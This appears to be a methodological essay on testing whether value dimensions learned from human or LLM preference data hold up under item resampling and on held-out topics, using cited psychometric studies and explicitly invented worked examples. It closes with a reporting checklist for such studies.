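Researchers increasingly give human questionnaires to language models, and a few shared dimensions seem to explain much of the difference between models' answers. For *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026), Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues gave 50 language models items from 45 questionnaires on personality, emotion, values and other subjects. They reduced each questionnaire to one score per model, gave all 45 scores the same variance, and looked for the components that explained most of the differences between models. The first component explained 47.1%, and the second only 12.0%. If the 50 models' scores were random and unrelated, the first component would explain about 8%.

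The 47.1% refers to the questionnaire scores, not the answers themselves. Each score captures only the main dimension of its questionnaire. For HEXACO, a 100-item personality questionnaire, that dimension accounted for 28.9% of the variation in the models' answers. The other differences between the models' HEXACO answers did not affect the result.

To see how much the component depended on the choice of questionnaires, Plisiecki and colleagues drew 45 questionnaires at random with replacement, recomputed the component, and repeated this 1,000 times. Drawing whole questionnaires resembles drawing whole topics. An average draw contains about 29 different questionnaires, and the repeats enter as duplicate columns. Duplicates can create false axes, but the risk is smaller here because the component is almost four times as large as the next.

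The 95% intervals show how far each model's position on the component moves as the set of questionnaires changes. They are not intervals for the 47.1%. The team rescaled the positions to the same spread after every draw, so the intervals don't reflect changes in that spread either. Every draw used the same 50 models, answers, treatment of missing scores and weights for turning answers into a questionnaire score. A full item resample would have recomputed those weights from a new selection of items within each questionnaire. Some questionnaires had missing scores. For one, on coping with stress, only two models had given complete answers, and the analysis filled in the other 48 scores with zeros.

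The models' answers also varied when the same item was repeated. In the few cases where a model received an identical item twice, its two answers matched 70.5% of the time, though averages over many items were much steadier. Changing the instructions had a larger effect. When the team asked models to answer in terms of whatever in their own processing corresponded to the human experience, a related score ranked the models quite differently (the rank correlation with the original order was 0.48). Resampling questionnaires under one set of instructions could not have revealed this difference.

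Several findings suggest that the component reflects how models present themselves more than what they value. Scores on a questionnaire designed to detect people who describe themselves too favourably had an absolute correlation of 0.91 with the component. Three psychology students also rated 300 items without seeing the models' answers, and the team compared these ratings with how strongly each item was related to the component. Models at one end agreed more with items about feelings and inner experience, and less with items that would make the respondent look good. The second effect was larger when the analysis included both. When the team told the models to answer as a typical human would, the variance of their answers fell by about 61%, which suggests that they had disagreed partly about whether to claim human experiences.

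This explanation is incomplete, because the six properties that the students rated accounted for only 22.1% of the differences in how strongly items were related to the component. The instruction to answer like a typical human may also have made answers more uniform for other reasons. But the risk for a value basis is clear. The 45 questionnaires include several on moral and political values. An analyst who saw only those could find a strong first axis that persisted in every resampling of the questions, and name it after a value even though it mostly measured a willingness to say "I feel".

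One of the 45 questionnaires was the Gavagai scale, which its developers describe as a reliable measure of nothing. A standard comparison with random data still found two factors in the models' answers.

### Applying these findings to preferences about AI outputs

Saucier's design would work well on crossed preference data. An analyst could sort prompts by type, keep the same raters, and compare the axes from a narrow pool of prompts with those from a wider one. Of the two public datasets, only Community Alignment's supplied prompts nearly allow this, but each person judged a small fraction of them.

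He also had an advantage that no prompt collection has, because familiar adjectives form a finite list and 500 of them can represent it fairly well. Saucier contrasts this with questionnaire sentences, which people can invent without end, and the same is true of prompts. An axis that appears in both halves of a prompt collection has held across different prompts of the same kind, but the personality results show how much can change with a different kind of item.

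The division into sevenths applies to particular questions put to Americans in early 2014, and there is no reason to expect the same proportions when people choose between chatbot responses. A taste for short answers may apply to almost every topic, which would make it far more predictable than an opinion on marijuana. But raters often see the two responses as equally good, which would make their choices less stable. Researchers could measure the proportions directly by having raters judge some of the same comparisons again a few weeks later.

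Even without those repeats, Lauderdale and colleagues could estimate the share that belongs to the axes, and they got nearly the same figure for ideology from the first wave of their survey alone. But they could not distinguish idiosyncratic opinion from instability using that wave, and the null result of Eldagla and colleagues leaves the same uncertainty. Personal weights may have added nothing to the population direction because raters have few stable tastes of their own, or because they have many but share too few of them for a small basis to capture. There would be little left to personalise in the first case, while in the second a system would have to learn each person's preferences topic by topic.

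In preference data, comparing two responses removes one part of response style, the rater's general generosity, but not the wish to look good. A rater might still pick the more respectable answer over the one they would find useful. The findings on language models matter most for studies that use models as simulated raters. The leading axis of a basis fitted to these models' choices may come from how developers trained them to talk about themselves, and human raters may not differ along it at all.

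## Deciding whether a dimension counts as stable

When researchers call a learned dimension stable, they may be making any of four claims, which the table lists from weak to strong.

| Claim about the refits | How to test it | A use that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| They make the same predictions | Correlate their scores for the same raters on a third set of responses | Choosing which response to show a user |
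| They also span the same subspace | Report every principal angle | Saying that disagreement lies within one small space |
| They also have the same number of axes | Choose K afresh in every refit | Saying that people's values vary along five dimensions |
| They also have the same individual axes | Apply one rotation rule to every refit, then match only order and signs | Naming an axis "autonomy versus tradition" |

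The first claim is enough for prediction, because any axes that give the same scores work equally well. Naming a dimension requires the last claim, because a name describes a single axis and may not fit that axis after a rotation. A developer who refits V but keeps users' old weights also needs the last claim, because a weight of 2 on the third column is meaningless if that column has changed.

Eldagla and colleagues fitted population directions to separate halves of their raters. These directions scored responses almost identically but were quite different vectors, so they satisfy the first claim and fail the second. Conversely, refits can share a subspace but place a rater at different points in it, so small principal angles don't replace a test of the predictions.

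Identical subspaces always have the same number of axes, but the third claim is still useful in practice because principal angles can miss a dimension that only one refit found. Refits can also agree on the wrong number. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, describes three clusters, two of them close together. An algorithm told to find two clusters will merge the close pair every time, so its answer is perfectly stable. In a simulation from *Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (2020), the data contained two clusters, but resampling methods selected four or six. Each of those numbers had one clearly best solution, which the refits kept finding.

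### Reading the two checks together

In the next table, a basis "predicts" a new topic if personal weights improve on the population direction there.

| | Predicts disagreement on new topics | Does not predict it |
|---|---|---|
| **Same axes after item resampling** | The dimensions are general, at least across the topics tested | The axes are bound to the topics in the item pool |
| **Different axes after item resampling** | The axes may be an arbitrary rotation of a sound subspace | There is no evidence yet of a shared dimension |

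An axis can survive resampling but fail on new topics, as in this invented example. A thousand raters judge 120 pairs of responses to parenting questions. The leading axis runs from letting the child choose to following family custom, and raters' weights on it correlate at 0.90 between random halves of the items. On new parenting questions, using personal weights raises prediction accuracy from 64% to 70%. On questions about work and medicine, accuracy stays at 64%, even after the analyst re-estimates everyone's weights from 20 judgements on those topics. So the axis itself failed to carry over, not just each rater's position on it. The analyst can report a dimension of autonomy versus tradition only for parenting.

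The opposite case, also invented, has two refits with two axes each, where the second pair is the first pair turned by 37 degrees. Matching axes have a congruence of 0.80, which is below the usual cut-offs. One rater has weights of 2 and 1 in the first refit, and 2.2 and −0.4 in the second. A response has loadings of 1 and −1 in the first refit, and 0.2 and −1.4 in the second. Its reward is

first refit: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1

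second refit: 2.2 × 0.2 + (−0.4) × (−1.4) = 1

Both refits raise accuracy on held-out topics from 64% to 68%, so the predictions are sound. But an analyst who named the second axis would describe this rater as leaning one way after the first refit and the other way after the second. This is most likely when two axes are about equal in size, because the data then barely determine their orientation. Von Luxburg describes the same effect in clustering, where symmetric data allow two equally good divisions and the algorithm switches between them from sample to sample.

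Unstable axes may predict well for reasons other than rotation. If the principal angles are large, the refits may have produced different vectors that happen to rank the responses alike, as with politeness and hedging. Or one stable axis may produce the whole gain while the others are noise. Setting everyone's personal weights on one axis to zero and measuring the loss in accuracy helps show how much of the gain depends on that axis.

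### Stable dimensions that are not values

Some lasting differences between people are about style. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which tests whether reward models can adapt to different users, varies the verbosity, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth of responses because earlier work found that these influence preferences in largely separate ways. An axis for any of the four could pass both checks, since a taste for short answers, for example, can apply to almost any topic.

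An average over raters can hide a dimension on which they have opposite preferences. On 66,540 held-out comparisons from Community Alignment, Eldagla and colleagues found that always picking the response with more words matched the rater's choice only 50.8% of the time. They concluded that length doesn't predict preference. That holds for raters as a whole, but the figure would also be close to 50% if half of them preferred long answers and half preferred short ones. Checking for such a split requires a separate figure for each rater.

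Answering habits are another source of stable differences. *Validity of Three IRT Models* cites research showing that tendencies such as agreeing with statements or choosing extreme ratings persist over time and across questionnaires. *Advancing Research on Racial–Ethnic Health Disparities* notes that habitual agreement can also create a spurious dimension, a factor made up of the negatively worded questions. Even raters who compare two responses may tend to pick whichever comes first. The tendency to give socially desirable answers can be just as persistent, both in people and in the language models that Plisiecki and colleagues studied.

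Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, show how to separate a trait from a habit. Their method needs items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. The trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while a habit of giving high answers moves both the same way. Let ρ be the correlation, across respondents, between their average answers to the two kinds. If the trait and the habit are independent and each average covers many items, the share of the differences due to the habit is

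(1 + ρ) / 2

For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 among 20,993 people and +0.68 among 56 language models, so the habit accounted for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. On tests where nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' answers had reliabilities of 0.85 to 0.96, which psychologists would normally take as evidence of a coherent trait. On balanced tests, the items barely correlated. Resampling the one-sided tests could not have exposed the problem, because every resample would also have been one-sided.

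The same design works for preferences between chatbot responses. To find out whether an axis reflects tradition or length, an analyst can collect two equal-sized sets of comparisons, one in which the more traditional response is longer and one in which it is shorter, and compute how often each rater picks the longer response in each set. A taste for length raises both rates, while a taste for tradition raises the first and lowers the second. If the two rates correlate positively across raters, length matters more than tradition.

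Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, use other tests to find features that predict people's choices without capturing the quality they want to measure. They scramble the words of a text to see whether a model can still predict its success, and they compare texts of similar length. To check their audit, they planted a footnote mark in 55% of the successful jokes and 15% of the unsuccessful ones, and the audit detected it. They also warn that controlling for length or topic changes what the model measures. If traditional answers tend to be longer because they explain a custom, comparing only answers of equal length removes part of what raters care about.

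A narrow pool of items makes almost any axis look stable. If ten items all correlate with one another at r, the averages over two random halves of five correlate at

5r / (1 + 4r)

Ten rewordings of one question might correlate with each other at 0.6, in which case two halves of five would correlate at 0.88. For ten varied political statements that correlate at 0.15, as in the Belgian voting tools, the halves would correlate at only 0.47, so the rewordings look far more stable even if the question is trivial.

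Perfectly repeatable rankings don't guarantee a meaningful structure. In *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), language models repeatedly sorted the same items into ranked piles. Qwen3-32B produced identical rankings every time, while GPT-5.1's rankings correlated at only 0.47 across repetitions. Models with highly repeatable rankings could still organise the items quite differently from people.

Raters can also give consistent answers while interpreting the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) give the example of two raters judging which response is more helpful, where one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each keeps to their own reading, they will produce a stable axis, and no consistency check will reveal the misunderstanding. The remedy may be a clearer question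 rather than a personalised model. Wu and Bodhwani recommend checking the label of any learned value with people, and testing whether the dimension predicts better than simple descriptors or a few of the person's earlier answers.

### Real differences that look unstable

Sometimes an axis disappears because too few items reveal it. Suppose only three of 60 items reveal a real difference, and a refit needs at least two of them to find the axis. However the analyst splits the items in half, only one half can contain two or more of the three, so the axis can't appear in both. An axis can also disappear because its signal is weak, and a planted-signal control can show how strong a preference must be for the method to detect it.

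People can also have lasting opinions about a single question. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) analysed 49 survey items that about 2,000 people had answered twice, typically four weeks apart. After subtracting each item's average, they found that 61.2% of the remaining variance was stable. Only 6.4 percentage points came from some people giving higher answers in general. The other 54.8 points came from how particular people answered particular questions. For example, someone might enjoy jazz more than most people do but dislike cilantro. The total is close to the 56% of political opinion that Lauderdale and colleagues classified as stable, although the questions were quite different.

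These 54.8 points include the effects of any axis that raises some answers and lowers others, so they are not all specific to single questions. A simple regression on people's earlier survey records predicted 15.35% of the variance in their differences from the item averages. So at least a quarter of the stable part was related to information in those records.

Ahn and colleagues also found that a model's failure to predict opinions is weak evidence that the opinions aren't real. They gave a language model a description of each person and scored its predictions. On ten policy questions, the model captured question-specific opinions that accounted for 13.4% of the variance, but on 29 other questions it captured only 0.4%. Stable question-specific opinions accounted for about half the variance in both sets (55.7% and 49.7%), so it would be wrong to conclude from the model's predictions that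 people had no settled views on the 29 questions.

Some scores are unstable because the rater has no preference. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where a rater had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart on different occasions. They judged that 25 involved no real preference. One rater, for example, gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. One rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion and 54 on another, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Such a rater does care about something, but the consideration that decides the score changes from one occasion to another.

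Ghafouri and colleagues list several signs of a genuine preference, including stability over time and correlation with related attitudes. Requiring correlation with related attitudes is risky because it would rule out the stable but idiosyncratic opinions that Lauderdale and colleagues found.

### Values that apply to one subject

Research on moral dilemmas shows how a label can be too broad for the items behind it. In a typical dilemma, the only way to save five people from a runaway trolley is to push a stranger in front of it. Researchers have called people who accept such sacrifices "utilitarian", which suggests an impartial concern for everyone's welfare. In *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015) found no association between accepting these sacrifices and showing that concern in other contexts.

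In a study of 194 Americans, those who accepted more sacrifices in the dilemmas were also more lenient about business misconduct, such as padding an expense account (correlation 0.25). This result would have passed a held-out-topic test. But people with a strong concern for the greater good should, if anything, have been stricter about self-interested cheating. The result suggests that the dimension extends beyond the dilemmas but that its name may be wrong.

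*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2017) presents a questionnaire that separately measures willingness to harm some people to help more, and impartial concern for everyone. It reports that the two attitudes were independent in the general public but closely associated among moral philosophers. A basis fitted to philosophers might therefore need only one axis where a basis fitted to the public needs two. Any claim about a dimension has to specify which people it covers as well as which topics.

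One could object that moral concerns are often specific to a topic, so a dimension shouldn't have to transfer to new topics to count as stable. Someone may have good reasons to defend individual choice in medical treatment but not in gun ownership. A dimension learned from medical questions would fail to predict their answers about guns, even though it describes something they care about deeply.

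This is a good reason not to dismiss the axis, but the claim about it has to be narrower. The failure counts against saying that raters differ in how much they value autonomy in general, but they may still differ in how much they value patients' autonomy. A developer could use the personal weights for medical prompts and the population direction elsewhere.

If an analyst tests a dimension on many topics, it will do well on one of them by chance. If they then limit the claim to that topic, say medicine, they need to test it on new medical items. And if every topic needs its own dimension, the set of dimensions summarises very little.

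### Comparing the results with chance

A fixed threshold, such as a congruence of 0.85, ignores how much agreement the design would produce by chance. Von Luxburg shows that even in data with no clusters, instability rises with the number of clusters the algorithm has to find. Choosing the number with the lowest instability therefore favours small numbers whatever the data contain. The usual correction is

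normalised instability = instability on the real data / instability on data without structure

In her experience this often makes no difference, though she hadn't studied it thoroughly. It can matter a great deal for value bases, because the agreement expected by chance depends heavily on the numbers of raters, items and axes.

A good comparison removes the thing in question and leaves everything else as it was.

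| Question | Comparison |
|---|---|
| Do raters share patterns of disagreement? | Shuffle each item's judgements among the people who rated it |
| Do the weights describe particular people? | Give each person's predictions to somebody else |
| Did the axis fail because the topic was new? | Hold out random groups of items of the same size |
| Does the axis match a named concept? | Refit with shuffled labels and measure the match again |

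Holding out a large topic leaves fewer items for fitting, so the random groups serve as a comparison. If accuracy falls just as much when the analyst holds out random items, the axis may only need more data.

Ahn and colleagues ran the second comparison on a language model's predictions of survey answers. The predictions explained 4.44% of the variance in people's differences from the item averages. When the researchers reassigned the predictions to other participants 10,000 times, the figure never exceeded 0.036%, so the predictions clearly contained some information about individuals. Yet predicting the average answer to each question was more accurate than using the language model in all four datasets they studied. A result can therefore be far above chance and still be no use for prediction.

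Beating random directions in the embedding space is also too low a standard here. The population direction of Eldagla and colleagues matched "factuality" better than 10,000 random directions did, with a cosine of only 0.035. After a refit with shuffled labels, the direction matched no concept better than the random directions did, so the original matches probably came from people's choices and not just from the shape of the embedding space.

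The analyst should repeat the whole procedure on each shuffled dataset, including the choice of K and the matching of axes, and count how often the results are as good as those from the real data. Testing several axes separately makes a false success more likely. With five independent tests at the 5% level, there is a 23% chance that at least one axis passes when none is real. Comparing each real axis with the best axis from each shuffled dataset avoids this problem.

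Shuffling the judgements removes any preference for long answers along with any real value, so an axis that measures only length will easily outperform the shuffled data. Comparisons balanced for length are still needed to distinguish a length preference from a real value.

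## What published papers report, and what a full report contains

Papers that learn a value basis from preference data usually report how well it predicts held-out choices, but little about whether other items would have produced the same basis. The table lists what four such papers report in their main texts and, for Eldagla and colleagues, also in the appendices.

| Paper | Held-out units | Repeated runs | Comparison of refitted axes | Held-out topics or task types |
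|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bose and colleagues | comparisons, prompts or interactions, depending on the dataset; half of the raters | 20 random splits | none, only the mean and spread of accuracy | none |
| Chen and colleagues | comparisons; whole raters | 5 seeds on Reddit summaries | none, only the mean and spread of accuracy | none |
| Luo and colleagues | two whole benchmarks | 20 draws of the examples that set the weights | none | new benchmarks, with scores for attributes and not for raters |
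| Eldagla and colleagues | conversation turns; 60 of 200 raters | 10 seeds, 5 splits of the turns, 2 halves of the raters | population and individual directions, but not axes | none, apart from one transfer of the population direction between datasets |

One of the four papers changed the items between fits and compared the resulting whole reward directions. None of the four tested whether a rater's weights fitted on some topics predict that rater's choices on another.

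This sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common the checks are. Even if half of all papers held out topics, four papers picked at random would all lack the test about 6% of the time. The four papers also aren't independent, because Eldagla and colleagues started from LoRe's code and Bose and colleagues used PAL as a baseline. The papers therefore share practices as well as datasets.

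The item check itself is not new, since Saucier ran it on personality words in 1997.

### What two surveys recommend

Wu and Bodhwani list stability under resampling and generalisation to new questions among useful checks, because a dimension can predict comparisons well without corresponding to any stable value or social group. They therefore want evidence of stability as well as accuracy, and they treat stability across tasks and over time as an open question.

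Their survey doesn't show how many papers follow this advice. The appendices classify the 70 works by type of contribution, publication status, objective and the people whose preferences define success, but have no column for refits or held-out questions. Only five of the works, including PAL, fall under "latent or method-defined preference structure", and reading those five would be a sensible way to start a count. The other three papers in the table are not in the survey.

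Wu and Bodhwani also propose a minimum reporting standard, which leaves out both checks. Under this standard, authors state their objective, whose preferences they target and how they sampled those people, how they collected the judgements and candidate responses, how they elicited the model's answers, and which metric they used to test the claim. A paper could meet all of these requirements even if its basis would change completely on a new set of prompts.

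Xu and Jurgens reviewed more than 110 works on disagreement between annotators. The measures they describe score predictions for individuals, groups or whole distributions of answers, and some newer ones score how well a model preserves the pattern of agreement between annotators. None of these measures involves refitting on different items. Yet Xu and Jurgens warn that disagreement is highly specific to datasets and domains, and that models may overfit to the noise in one dataset. They also found that models rarely represent the task, such as the wording of the instructions or the choice of labels, which makes transfer between task types hard to study.

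### Why papers leave the checks out

Papers probably omit new topics mainly because of convention. Chen and colleagues name two kinds of generalisation that matter for a personalised reward model: new pairs of responses for familiar users, and new users. Bose and colleagues report the same two. A results table with only those two columns leaves out new topics, and later papers must include the same columns for their results to be comparable with earlier ones.

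The theory follows the same convention. Let D be the length of the embedding, K the number of prototype users, N the number of users and m the number of comparisons from each. Chen and colleagues prove that the extra error on new pairs, compared with the best model of this kind, shrinks roughly as

√((D² + KD + KN) / (Nm))

When N is at least of the order of D², this becomes √(K/m), so the number of comparisons each person needs is only proportional to K. For D = 1,000, that requires on the order of a million users. But the proof assumes that all items, old and new, are drawn independently and spread evenly over every direction of the embedding space. Under this assumption, the items differ on everything a person might have a preference about, and new topics can't differ from earlier ones. The result therefore applies to new items of the same kind, but not to the shift between topics that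 a held-out-topic test is meant to detect.

Sparse data is a better reason not to halve each rater's items on some datasets than on others. In the PRISM experiment of Bose and colleagues, familiar raters had an average of 3.84 training examples each, so halving them would leave about two, too few to place anyone on several axes. Their other datasets have no such shortage. The Reddit workers had labelled about 4,000 pairs each on average, half of them reserved for training, and the experiment used at most 150. The average worker could therefore have supplied 13 non-overlapping training sets of 150 pairs. The simulated raters could have judged any of 9,402 training prompts, and each received 45.

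The data may also contain too little disagreement. Chen and colleagues attribute this to strict instructions, the monitoring of labelers' performance, and the large share of judgements that comes from a few people. If they are right, the axes would vary a great deal between refits. That variation would be worth reporting, since readers could otherwise mistake the axes for real differences between people.

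Refitting takes little time or money when a method works on stored embeddings, so neither is a good excuse for skipping it. Eldagla and colleagues spent less than $15 on GPU time to extract all their embeddings, then ran every fit of the basis on an ordinary processor. At three minutes per fit, 100 refits with fixed settings would take five hours, and leaving out each of 22 topics in turn would take just over an hour. If those three-minute fits ran for only 1,500 training steps, the 10,000 needed for stable directions would take about 20 minutes per fit, or 33 hours for 100 refits.

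Choosing all the settings again in every refit takes much longer, about 34 days for 100 repeats in the earlier estimate. But the exact penalties hardly matter, so an analyst could fix them and choose only the number of axes. With five candidate values and five inner groups, each repeat needs 26 fits, and 20 repeats take 26 hours.

Some refits need even less computation. Bose and colleagues had already fitted their model on 20 random splits, so they needed only to save the 20 bases and compare them. For the method of Luo and colleagues, the covariance matrix of the whole collection is a weighted average of the matrices from its sources, provided they all use the same centring. An analyst who stores one matrix per source can therefore subtract any source's contribution and recompute the axes without reprocessing the 550,000 comparisons. Computation is a serious obstacle only when a method also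 trains the underlying language model, as the larger versions of PAL do.

A paper that aims only at prediction can report less about its axes, but it still needs to report results on new topics, because users will bring them. Bose and colleagues say they want to predict familiar users' choices on new prompts, but a random half of each person's existing conversations is a narrow sample of such prompts.

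Eldagla and colleagues don't interpret the individual columns of their basis, so they didn't need to compare them, but they could still have compared the subspaces.

Luo and colleagues interpret single axes, so their paper most needs a full report. With their smaller reward model, the axis labelled head_9 was the best of 100 at picking the more humorous response, with an accuracy of 96%. With the larger model, the best were head_7 and head_37. These may or may not capture the same dimension as head_9, and correlating the axes' scores on the same responses would help to settle it. Picking the best of 100 axes on a little over 80 examples also overstates that axis's accuracy. If all 100 guessed independently at random, the best would still average about 64%. An accuracy of 96% is far above that, so head_9 picks up something related to humour, but the label needs to be checked on a refit before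 anyone relies on it.

### A checklist and a filled-in specimen

In this invented study, 300 raters each choose the more helpful of two responses to 120 requests for advice, 20 on each of six topics. This gives 36,000 judgements. The left column is the checklist. A paper that claims only that its dimensions predict choices can leave out the rows on named axes and length.

| What to report | Specimen entry |
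|---|---|
| Claim | Two axes describe how raters disagree about everyday advice and predict disagreement on new topics. The first axis is "directness". |
| Raters | 300 adults in one country, from an online panel. Every rater judged every item (a crossed design). |
| Items | A language model drafted the prompts and responses under instructions to avoid politics. |
| Topics | Two readers sorted the prompts without seeing any judgements. They moved one about a religious school from parenting to religion and found no near-duplicates across topics. |
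| Task types | One: choosing between two pieces of advice. |
| Leakage check | The analysts read 50 items exactly as the embedding model received them. Shuffling the labels before preprocessing gave an accuracy of 50.1%. |
| Split | Whole topics. Each prompt keeps its responses and everyone's judgements. |
| Choice of settings | One to five axes and three penalties, chosen by holding out each of the five training topics in turn. |
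| Item resampling | 20 random splits into halves of 60 items, ten per topic. Each half chose its own settings, using five random groups of items. |
| Number of axes | Two in 33 of the 40 refits, three in the other 7. |
| Effect of starting values | Over ten fits to the same items, all canonical correlations between rater weights exceeded 0.99. |
| Agreement between halves | Canonical correlations between rater weights of 0.81 and 0.46, against 0.10 and 0.03 on shuffled judgements. |
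| Agreement on named axes | Correlations of 0.79 and 0.41 after varimax in each half, with only the order and signs matched. |
| Length | The more direct response is longer in half of the items and shorter in the rest. Raters' rates of choosing the longer response correlate at −0.60 between the two sets, so a taste for length explains about 20% of the differences in those rates. |
| Baselines on held-out topics | Pretrained reward model 63%, shared direction 67%, weights predicted from demographics 68%, personal weights 70%. |
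| Computing | 3,496 fits, or about 100 hours one after another. |

The results for held-out topics need a separate table. The ceilings come from five items per topic that every rater judged again two weeks later.

| Held-out topic | Shared direction | With personal weights | Gain in points | Ceiling for any model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parenting | 66% | 71% | 5 | 82–90% |
| Work | 68% | 72% | 4 | 80–89% |
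| Friendship | 65% | 69% | 4 | 78–87% |
| Money | 70% | 73% | 3 | 82–90% |
| Health | 72% | 74% | 2 | 84–91% |
| Religion | 61% | 61% | 0 | 86–92% |
| *Average* | 67% | 70% | 3.0 | |

When the six topics are treated as the sample, the 95% interval for the average gain is 1.1 to 4.9 points. The basis therefore predicts some disagreement on new topics of this kind, but it remains well below the ceiling on all of them.

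The two axes gave no gain on religion, and the paper should report this exception next to the average. Raters contradicted themselves least on religion, so they have settled preferences there that the axes don't capture. The analysts also re-estimated everyone's weights from ten of the religion items and tested them on the other ten. There was again no gain, so the axes themselves failed to carry over to religion.

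The paper can keep its name for the first axis, because raters' positions on that axis correlate at 0.79 between two non-overlapping halves of the items, which corresponds to 0.88 for the full set, and length explains only a small part of the axis. For the second axis, the correlation is 0.41, or 0.58 for the full set, so the paper should use that axis for prediction but leave it unnamed. The claim should also stay limited to everyday advice, because the raters never judged summaries, political answers or any other kind of response.
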